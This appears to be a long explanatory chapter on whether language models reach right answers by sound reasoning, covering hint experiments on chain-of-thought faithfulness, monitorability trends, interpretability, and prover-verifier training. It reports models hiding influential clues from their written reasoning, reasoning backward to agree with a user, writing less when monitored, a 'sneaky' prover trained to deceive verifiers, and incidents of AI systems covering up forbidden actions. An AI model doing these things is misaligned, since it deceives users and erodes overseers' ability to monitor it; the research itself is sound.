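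Mistakes in an answer key can help show when a model has recalled an answer instead of working it out. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key may well have seen that answer before, although it could also have made the same mistake as the question's writer.

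A more direct approach is to use new questions. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems that appear in no public source. The models answered 59 percent correctly. Adding an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, although it changed neither the right answer nor the way to find it. So some of the right answers depended on how the problem looked, perhaps because it resembled a familiar one. But irrelevant details can also distract someone who is reasoning properly, so the drop doesn't measure how often the models relied on recall.

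When Akimitsu asked for explanations of the original problems, 62.2 percent of answers were right, but only 57.9 percent of responses contained correct reasoning. Missing explanations could account for the whole gap, because about 7 percent of responses had no explanation and Akimitsu counted these as incorrect reasoning. The gap therefore doesn't establish that any answers were right by coincidence.

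The table applies the guessing formula to all these cases, assuming 60 percent of derivations are correct. The last two columns give the share of right answers that come from faulty derivations.

| How the faulty derivations get the answer | $g$ | One question | Three varied questions, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a number from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.07% | Practically none |
| Guessing among four options | 0.25 | 14% | 1% |
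| A clue that is right 90 percent of the time | 0.9 | 38% | 33% |
| Recall of known answers | 1 | 40% | 40% |

In the last two rows, asking more questions barely helps, because the varied questions still contain the clue or the solver has seen them too. Writing questions where the clue points to the wrong answer, or questions that nobody has published, is more useful.

### How often language models are right for the wrong reasons

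Advani reports that 50 to 69 percent of right answers, depending on the model, came from flawed reasoning. In the study, three small language models wrote 10,734 solutions to mathematics word problems, science questions, and questions that require combining several facts. Three larger AI models graded each step as right (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani counted a solution as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

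This score measures the average quality of the steps, not whether the argument works. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, even if the wrong step is a remark that the answer doesn't depend on, while a ten-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.9 and passes, even if that step invalidates the argument. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss failures of the argument as a whole. The three graders agreed fairly well, but they could still make the same mistakes.

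Guessing can't explain a rate this high. Lucky guesses can make up at most a fraction $g$ of all answers. If $g$ is 1 percent and half of all answers are right, at most 2 percent of the right ones are lucky. Advani's average rate for the mathematics word problems, where a model has to supply a number, is 55 percent. So either many of the flaws were harmless, or the graders were too strict, or the models got their answers in a way that the written steps don't show.

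*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition for engineering problems. Its program recalculates the arithmetic in each solution and flags any result that doesn't follow from the numbers beside it. Among 11 models, the share of right answers with at least one flag ranged from 0.6 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 23.2 percent for Qwen3-235B. A domain expert confirmed that 171 of 189 flags were real slips. But the Qwen model showed about three times as many calculations per solution, so it had more chances to make a visible slip.

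The arithmetic check also misses many flawed steps. In a separate exercise, experts marked the flawed steps in 300 solutions by five other models. The check and an AI judge together found only 36 percent of those in solutions with right answers. Misstated rules are especially hard to catch. For example, a solution might define force as mass times *velocity*, then multiply the mass by the acceleration and get the right force. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with right answers. Their automatic numerical checks caught none of them, and each of the four AI judges caught at most a third.

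The rates of 0.6 to 23.2 percent therefore probably underestimate the total rate of flawed reasoning. Dividing them by 0.36 wouldn't correct them, because that figure was measured on steps instead of answers, and on different models.

Yeadon and colleagues provide better evidence about strong models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models when the study began, each solved 79 hard physics problems. Of their 154 right answers, 24 had at least one false step, or about 16 percent. But in only two did the argument for the answer actually fail. These are the violin and the values below 14. The other 22 errors were harmless to the answer:

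- Eight were in an approach that the model was only trying out, or that it later repaired.
- Seven were in additional remarks.
- Seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that were too small to change the answer or didn't affect it.

| Study | Models | What counts as flawed | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Three small models | An average step score below 0.8 | 50–69% |
| Gull and colleagues | Eleven models of various sizes | A displayed calculation that doesn't follow | 0.6–23.2% |
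| Yeadon and colleagues | Three leading models | Any false step | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The same three | A failure in the argument for the answer | 1.3% |

Advani's figures shouldn't be applied to the strongest models. The 1.3 percent figure is closest to what most people would mean by right for the wrong reason, but it is based on only two cases and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 percent. Yeadon and colleagues also left out multiple-choice questions and questions that only required recalling a fact, so lucky guesses and recall should be less common there than in ordinary use. Some of the labels are also uncertain. Physicists and AI reviewers agreed only 79 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author decided the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

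*Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models look for defects in solutions by the model nemotron-3-super to competition mathematics problems. Solutions with right answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while those with wrong answers averaged 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so few right answers can be lucky guesses. If a defect in a solution with a right answer really is fatal, the answer must have come from something other than the written argument.

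Knowing the right answer doesn't always help a checker find bad reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues had eight AI models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the official answer. Having the official answer raised the share of flawed solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's final answer was wrong, but made no detectable improvement when it was right.

Seven of these models were then told that a solution's wrong answer was correct. They made many more mistakes, even in cases where they had already found the exact faulty step without seeing any answer. In those cases, they accepted the solution 55 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent when they were given the true answer. If the goal is to judge the reasoning, the checker should therefore do so before seeing any answer.

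### When a faulty derivation matters

Philosophers have a similar problem about knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, a man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. He has a true belief and a reason for it, but most philosophers would say that he doesn't know the time. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in a 1963 paper, where he argued that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. One explanation is that the belief could too easily have been false, since the same clock would have misled the man ten minutes later. A tester who changes the input to a program is looking for the same weakness. The man can still use his correct belief to catch a train, so how much the luck matters in practice depends on what he uses the clock for next.

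If a sound check has accepted an answer, a flaw in the derivation can't make that answer wrong. A flaw matters much more if nobody can check the answer fully. Suppose the reasoning is sound with probability $s$, and faulty reasoning still gives the right answer with probability $g$. Before reading the reasoning, a user can expect the answer to be right with probability $s + (1-s)g$. If the argument turns out to be faulty, that falls to $g$. With $s = 0.6$ and faulty reasoning that does no better than a random guess at a whole number from 0 to 999, it falls from 60 percent to 0.1 percent, so the user should discard the answer. If the faulty reasoning uses a clue that is right 90 percent of the time, it falls only from 96 to 90 percent. Users rarely know $g$, however, and a clue that worked in the past may not work on their question. A false step in a side remark should lower confidence much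 less, because the answer doesn't depend on it.

The reasoning also matters if someone will use the method again. The pneumonia network may be right about every patient in the test and still fail at the next hospital. In software, Abou Assi and colleagues warn that an unrelated change to the code can expose a hidden fault. Suppose another programmer changes the program above so that it reports whether the square is more than 8 instead of more than 5. For $x = 3$ it now answers "no", because it computes $3 + 3 = 6$ instead of the square, which is 9. The change is correct, but it will look like the cause of the failure.

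A method can work even when the explanation for it is wrong, as the history of calculus shows. Berkeley compared users of calculus to sailors who follow rules from astronomy and geometry without understanding them. The sailors can rely on those rules because other people have worked out why they hold. Users of a learned shortcut usually don't have that assurance, so they have to test it wherever they want to use it.

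## Reading the reasoning a machine gives

In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the team's paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traces a different calculation inside the network. One set of components estimated the total at around 92. Another worked out that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest such number to 92 is 95.

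Like Ben's working for 16/64, the written explanation is correct but unfaithful. It shows that 36 + 59 = 95, but not how the machine got that answer. An argument supports its conclusion if its steps hold, no matter who wrote it or why, but a report of a derivation is useful only to the extent that it describes what actually happened.

### Checking the argument step by step

Reading a solution from top to bottom and nodding along is a poor way to find mistakes. A more careful reader can do four things:

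1. List the claims, one to a line, and separate the facts given in the question from the claims the solution derives.
2. For each derived claim, note what it rests on, and ask whether it follows from that alone.
3. Go back to the given facts and find where the solution uses each one.
4. Redo the arithmetic.

Suppose a 600-liter tank starts half full. One pipe could fill the empty tank in 4 hours and another in 6, while a drain could empty the full tank in 12. With all three open, how long does the tank take to fill? A model answers "3 hours" and gives these steps:

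| Line | Claim | Rests on | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first pipe adds 150 liters an hour | 600 liters, 4 hours | 600 / 4 = 150 |
| 2 | The second pipe adds 100 liters an hour | 600 liters, 6 hours | 600 / 6 = 100 |
| 3 | The drain removes 50 liters an hour | 600 liters, 12 hours | 600 / 12 = 50 |
| 4 | The tank gains 200 liters an hour | Lines 1, 2 and 3 | 150 + 100 − 50 = 200 |
| 5 | The tank takes 3 hours to fill | 600 liters, line 4 | 600 / 200 = 3, but only if the tank starts empty |

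The arithmetic is right in every line, but a reader can spot the mistake because no line uses the fact that the tank starts half full. The tank needs only 300 more liters, so the correct answer is an hour and a half.

If a proof never uses one of its assumptions, the same argument works without that assumption, and the reader can test the result. For example, an argument that $\sqrt{x^2} = x$ for every positive $x$, which never uses the word "positive", would also prove that $\sqrt{(-3)^2} = -3$, which is false, so the argument must contain a wrong step. Outside a proof, an unused fact isn't always a sign of trouble, since a question may include irrelevant details such as the color of a tank.

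Redoing the arithmetic is tedious but catches many errors. Gull and colleagues had domain experts examine wrong answers to the engineering problems described in the previous section, and the experts traced most of them to calculation errors. For the four lowest-scoring models, solutions with wrong answers still contained 46 to 59 percent of the intermediate values in the correct solution. A reader who finds the error may therefore be able to fix the solution instead of discarding it.

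Long arguments are much harder to check this way because small doubts about each step accumulate. If a reader is 99 percent sure of each of 50 steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all 50 hold is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60 percent.

### How well people check arguments

In 2005 Lara Alcock and Keith Weber gave 13 mathematics undergraduates a short proof that $\sqrt{n}$ grows without limit as $n$ increases. The proof showed that each term is larger than the one before and concluded that the terms must grow without limit. This doesn't follow, because the numbers ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on also keep increasing but never pass 1. Six students rejected the proof, only two of them for a good reason. Most of the others could see the gap once the interviewer pointed them to that step. They seem to have been able to check the inference but not to have stopped to do so, which supports the second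 item in the list above.

Experts disagree too. In 2013, Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 mathematicians whether a short calculus proof was valid, and 27 percent said yes while 73 percent said no. The mathematics was elementary, so they probably had different standards for what a proof may leave out. Two careful readers can therefore disagree about whether a proof is valid even if both understand the mathematics correctly.

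A much better result comes from the preparation of Gull and colleagues' test. Its problems come from templates, small programs that generate an engineering problem and a worked solution. In each of five branches of engineering, three experts reviewed 30 genuine templates mixed with four that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, without being told which were which. Every expert rejected all four spoiled templates, for 60 correct rejections out of 60. Three AI models had already screened the genuine templates and passed 147 of the 150, but a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those 147 in the first round.

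These experts had an advantage over most readers because they solved one instance of each template by hand before seeing the worked solution. A reader who has already found an answer notices when a text departs from it. But solving the problem first takes most of the effort that checking is meant to save, and it is impossible when the problem is beyond the reader's ability. The earlier caution about planted errors also applies here.

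### When an explanation helps a decision

In many experiments, researchers have given people an AI system's advice along with an explanation, hoping that the person and the system together would do better than either alone. Usually they didn't. To explain these results, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation, even one that spells out the system's reasoning, is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

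Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time and a person checking its answers would be right 70 percent of the time on her own. If she can't tell which answers are wrong, the best she can do is accept them all, and the pair scores 90 percent. If the explanations let her recognize every wrong answer, she could work out those cases herself, and getting 70 percent of them right would raise the pair's score to $90 + 0.7 \times 10 = 97$ percent. The whole gain comes from her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

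Fok and Weld distinguish between judging a person's reliance on a system by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. In the first case above, the person accepts every answer, including the 10 percent that are wrong. Judged by outcome, she relied on the system too much in those cases, but her strategy was appropriate because accepting everything was the best policy available to her.

An explanation that doesn't help people check an answer can make a wrong answer more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with people who judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from law school admission tests. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct.

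Chenglei Si and colleagues found something similar in 2023 when they asked people to judge whether factual claims were true. Some participants read ChatGPT's explanation and others read passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and those who read explanations were faster. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, its readers judged only about a third of the claims correctly, compared with about half for people who had no help. Participants could check a claim against a Wikipedia passage, but ChatGPT's explanation often just restated the claim in more detail.

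Explanations do help when they are easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, also in 2023, had people solve mazes with an AI system that suggested an exit and sometimes highlighted the path to it. In difficult mazes, the highlighted path made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. People can trace the path in seconds instead of spending minutes solving the maze, so it works like one of the certificates described earlier.

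Fok and Weld argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. This is convincing for the kind of prediction these experiments often used, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which no text can confirm today. It is less true of mathematics and programming, where much recent AI work takes place. "Only useful" is also too strong when the user isn't deciding whether to accept advice, since an engineer might use an explanation to find a bug, or a student might learn from it.

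### The hint experiments

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers need to compare it with something they know about how the model actually reached its answer. They usually do this by asking the same question twice, once as it stands and once with a clue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the clue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the clue.

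Miles Turpin and colleagues made this design well known in 2023 with tests of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One clue was a user's remark that he thought a certain option was right. Another was a set of worked examples in which the answer was always A. Clues like these lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the clue pointed to, and only one mentioned the clue.

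In one case, a model had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without a clue, it wrote that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, so the sentence is plausible. With a clue pointing to "implausible", it wrote that "the eighteen" probably refers to a yard line in another sport. A reader could not tell from the second explanation that the model had been given a clue. But a reader who knows soccer would reject the argument without needing to know why the model wrote it.

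Those models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2025 with two that had. They used six kinds of clue, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's formatting, and an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent. The texts that left out the clue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

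Such figures need a correction, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Suppose that in 100 questions, a model switches to the clue's answer 30 times and mentions the clue in 9 of those 30. The uncorrected rate of mentioning the clue is 30 percent. If the model would have switched to the same answer 10 times without the clue, the clue caused only about 20 of the switches, and the rate is closer to 9 in 20, or 45 percent.

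OpenAI's later *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes tests of this kind in a larger set that measures how much a reader can learn about a model's behavior from its chain of thought. In *intervention* tests, the researchers change something, such as adding a clue, and the reader tries to detect the effect from the text. In *process* tests, the reader tries to tell which of several routes to the answer the model took. In *outcome-property* tests, the reader tries to tell whether the output has some particular feature. The score is the share of real cases the reader catches multiplied by the share of other cases the reader correctly lets pass. A reader who catches 80 percent and correctly passes 90 percent scores 0.72, while one who flags everything scores 0.

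*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) also guards against random changes with cross-fitting, which uses one set of runs to decide which questions the clue affects and a different set to measure the result. If the same runs did both, switches that happened by chance could get a question selected and also inflate its score.

*Monitoring Monitorability* concludes that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought are typically more so. Anthropic's finding that the chains of thought which left out the clue were longer seems to conflict with this, but the two studies compare different things. *Monitoring Monitorability* relates how long models reason to how much a reader can learn, across many kinds of test. Anthropic's study compares chains of thought from a single model, all written after a clue, and the longer ones may have needed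 the extra length to argue for an answer the clue had already supplied.

If a model's written reasoning leaves out a clue that influenced its answer, the reasoning is incomplete, but not everything in it is necessarily made up. A model can pick up on a professor's opinion without any working, so it has little to write down. METR tried the experiment in 2025 with clues that took real work to decode, and the models nearly always wrote that work out. This evidence suggests that written reasoning is a better record of steps the model couldn't have taken without writing. Reasoning that does mention the clue has passed a test only on that point, and the rest of it could still be unfaithful.

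Developers' own tests suggest that the newest models' reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind has said the same of Gemini 4 Argon compared with earlier versions, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). These are overall results, so they don't show how much less often the models would mention a clue. More reassuringly, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, their reasoning text still showed what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully falsified it.

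A newer complication is that models may take account of who is reading their reasoning. During one test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a program was monitoring them. A model that recognizes a hint experiment as a test might mention the hint there but omit it in ordinary use, so the experiment would overstate the model's faithfulness.

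### Solving problems without writing the steps

The METR result is reassuring only if models still have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For the models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes by the same measure.

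AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as one of several properties that have made models easy to oversee and are now weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. Anthropic has seen the same trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

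OpenAI looked for the causes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link the ability to how well the base model predicts text. (The base model is the network after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, before developers train it to follow instructions and reason.) The usual measure is *perplexity*. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, then

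$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Wang, Low and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity tend to reason better without written steps. A plausible reason is that good prediction sometimes requires working something out. For example, to predict the next token after "37 times 48 is", a network has to do the multiplication before it writes anything.

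draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models. A correlation across models could partly reflect other things that improved at the same time. But if perplexity does drive the effect, it is an awkward one, because developers lower perplexity on purpose. It is one of the main ways they make models more capable.

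Wang, Low and colleagues found that some changes to a network's architecture also improve reasoning without written steps. One candidate is the looped transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps before producing each token. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra reportedly works this way.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models followed instructions about the form or wording of their reasoning at most 15.4 percent of the time. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, although they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't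 show how often models omit things unprompted. Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control.

They call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may still write out its real working, just as a good student may do a sum on paper that she could have done in her head. But the earlier argument that the text serves as working memory is now weaker. It still applies to long enough problems, but for GPT-6 Astra those may now be problems that would take a strong student more than 40 minutes.

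As arguments, the texts lose nothing, since a model that found a proof silently can still write one out.

### Reading the internal computation

If researchers can't trust the text as a report of the derivation, they can look at the derivation itself. A network's intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record all of them but, as with the weights, have trouble finding out what they mean.

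One approach is to train a simple classifier to read some fact off the activations. This can show that the information is present, but not that the network used it. To test whether it did, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies this test to a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The paper found activity representing Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step, even though it never wrote the word.

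The same paper shows a model reasoning backward. A user asked for $5 \times \cos(23423)$, rounded down to a whole number, and said he had got 4 by hand. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that the cosine is 0.8, so the answer is $5 \times 0.8 = 4$. Inside the network, the model had worked backward from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would give that answer, then presented the 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

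A reader with a calculator could have rejected this argument without access to the network, because the cosine isn't 0.8 in either radians or degrees. In radians it is about 0.755, so the answer should be 3. In degrees it is about 0.921, so the answer is 4 after all. But a calculator can't show where the 0.8 came from, and that matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model will agree with the next user's mistake.

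Other papers in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* look at calculations that models don't normally write down. One found a geometric structure behind the way a model counts its position in a line of text to decide where to break the line. Another, from October 2025, found evidence that models can sometimes detect their own internal states. The researchers inserted activity representing a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models named the concept about 20 percent of the time. A model's report about itself can therefore be connected to what is happening inside it, but detection this unreliable is a weak basis for trusting a derivation.

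These methods have serious limits as a check. In 2025 the Anthropic team said its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and that understanding a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The method also relies on a more readable substitute that imitates the original network imperfectly. Even a complete trace, like the record of a program's run discussed earlier, wouldn't show that the answer is right. The trace of 36 + 59 seems to show this only because the reader already knows how addition works.

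For years Anthropic's team tried to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into components that people can interpret and describing how those components interact. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had turned to research likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason was that a complete account had proved difficult. Another was that current models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes reading their text less informative. Also, after several incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators wanted to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which often doesn't require an account of the whole network.

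Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's change from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems and measuring progress by experiment. Full explanations may still be possible, but two leading teams now give priority to nearer goals, so anyone deciding whether to accept a machine's answer should not expect a full explanation soon.

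Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production. Like the reasoning a model gives, a translation can be unfaithful to how the model derived its output. Researchers can test a translation by changing the activity it describes and checking whether the model's behavior changes to match. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

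## Training models to write reasoning that others can check

Developers can train a model to write its reasoning differently, while readers have to work with whatever it produces. Much of the training on mathematics rewards only a correct final answer, regardless of how clearly the model writes its reasoning.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer as it solved each question in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They reliably judged solutions from before this training, but were slower and made more mistakes with later ones, especially on questions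 the model often got wrong, where readers most need to notice errors.

Rewarding whole proofs instead of answers doesn't guarantee readable proofs either. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small model that was trained to write olympiad proofs and tends to work through long computations instead of finding a structural idea early. The paper suggests that current training methods favor this style. Correct proofs of the same problem can differ greatly, as *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) points out, but a reward for correctness alone treats them all the same.

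### The prover–verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues call a text legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors. To keep solutions legible, they trained a model, the *prover*, in a game with a much smaller *verifier*. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The goals are approximate completeness and soundness, as in the interactive proofs described earlier, but this verifier has to learn its test from examples.

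The small verifier stands in for a human reader, in the hope that text a weak model can check will also be easier for people to check. The game worked with a verifier that had taken about a thousandth of the prover's compute to train, but training became unstable with one that had taken a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

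The questions came from a standard collection of grade-school word problems, plus 100,000 more that ChatGPT had generated. All had known answers, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer matched. Half the questions trained the prover and half the verifier. Each round started both models afresh and had two phases:

1. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem $x$, a right one $z_r$ and a wrong one $z_w$, written by the original model and by the provers of earlier rounds. If $V(x,z)$ is its score for solution $z$, training raises the average of $\ln \sigma\big(V(x,z_r) - V(x,z_w)\big)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The right solution should therefore score well above the wrong one.
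2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning against that verifier, in both roles.

Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score in its batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution fits the role if it is correct and the role is helpful, or wrong and the role is sneaky. The prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

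For example, suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which average 1.

| Final answer | $V'$ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets a lower reward for the third solution, which has the right answer, than for the second, which is wrong but fairly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately designed the reward to put convincingness ahead of correctness. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, training went worse. They suspect that the two roles then developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

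The reward measures correctness only by the final answer. A convincing solution that reaches the right answer by faulty steps therefore earns the helpful prover as much as a sound one.

### What legibility costs

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover's accuracy rose, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the loss at 20 percentage points, with about 60 percent accuracy compared with 80.

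The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single subtle flaw, such as translating a sentence of the question into the wrong equation. The contractors caught fewer of these flaws as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this finding came from a pilot study with design flaws.

Encouragingly, training against a small model also made the solutions easier for people to check. But the problems were easy, the solutions were fairly standard, and the readers had little time. The experiment doesn't show that a mathematician with a week to check a research proof would find errors more easily if it were written this way.

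Kirchner and colleagues also thought the tax might be avoidable. In their setup, the model used the same text to work out the answer and to persuade the verifier. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee first trained a *solver* only to produce correct answers, then trained a *translator* to rewrite each of the solver's solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check. The translator has two roles. In the role they call faithful, it must keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and it sees the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

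For each problem, the translator writes four versions in the same role. Let $v'$ be a version's verifier score, adjusted so that the group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the answer breaks the role's rule, or } v' \le 0, \\ -v' & \text{if the role is faithful but the solver's answer is wrong,} \\ v' & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The middle line discourages the translator from making a wrong answer very convincing. But a version with a below-average score loses 2, which is more than $v'$ can reach in a group of four, so when the solver is wrong, the translator loses least by being slightly more convincing than average.

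On 1,024 test problems, the trained solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 percent. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. The same kind of model trained in an ordinary prover–verifier game was right only 22.3 percent of the time. That comparison probably exaggerates the accuracy lost by training a model to write checkable proofs, because the ordinary prover couldn't reason privately before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have hurt it.

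A translator can keep the solver's accuracy just by copying its answers, so the more important test is whether the new text is easier to check. The translations became shorter and better organized, and the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. The solver was also wrong on 43 percent of the problems, so a translator that keeps its answers must regularly argue for wrong ones, and the method works only if readers catch the errors in those arguments.

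### An argument or a report?

Kim and Lee's "faithful" means only that the translation ends in the same answer, not that it reflects how the solver got there.

Suppose a solver working on the half-full tank problem from the previous section first gets 3 hours by leaving out the water already in the tank, then corrects its answer to 1.5 hours. A translator could write that the tank needs 300 more liters, gains 200 liters an hour, and so takes 1.5 hours to fill. This is a better argument than the original because it has fewer lines to check, but it is an incomplete report of the solver's reasoning because it leaves out the mistake the solver corrected.

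The translator could also write that, with the pipes and drain open, $\tfrac14 + \tfrac16 - \tfrac1{12} = \tfrac13$ of the tank fills each hour, so half a tank takes 1.5 hours. This argument is sound even if the solver never used fractions. The game rewards the translator for keeping the solver's answer and writing a solution the verifier accepts, not for keeping the solver's method.

A translation could serve as both if somebody checked that each of its steps matched a step in the solver's text. Even then, it would be only as faithful as that text, which may leave out what influenced the answer. Keeping both the solver's text and the translation seems better. Kirchner and colleagues note that training a model's chain of thought to please a reader could encourage the model to hide its intentions. A separate translator leaves the chain of thought unchanged, so developers can still read it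 for signs of trouble while users check the translation.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Developers can also reward each step of the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this with rewarding only the final answer, using grade-school problems. Some of the methods used a *reward model*, a second model that learns to score solutions. One kind learned from people's judgments of whether the steps so far were correct, and another learned only from whether the final answer was correct.

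| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then rewards for steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human-written solutions, then a reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

In all three rows, a reward model also chose among 96 attempts at each problem. The first two rows suggest that rewarding steps matters much more for the reasoning than for the answers. But the model in the last row did as well without any labels on steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model trained on answers had learned to predict whether the steps were right, more accurately than it predicted whether the answers were. They caution that this may be peculiar to these problems. The figures for flawed reasoning are also rough. The 12.4 percent could be anywhere from 2.1 to 22.8 percent, depending on whether both human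 raters or only one had to find a mistake.

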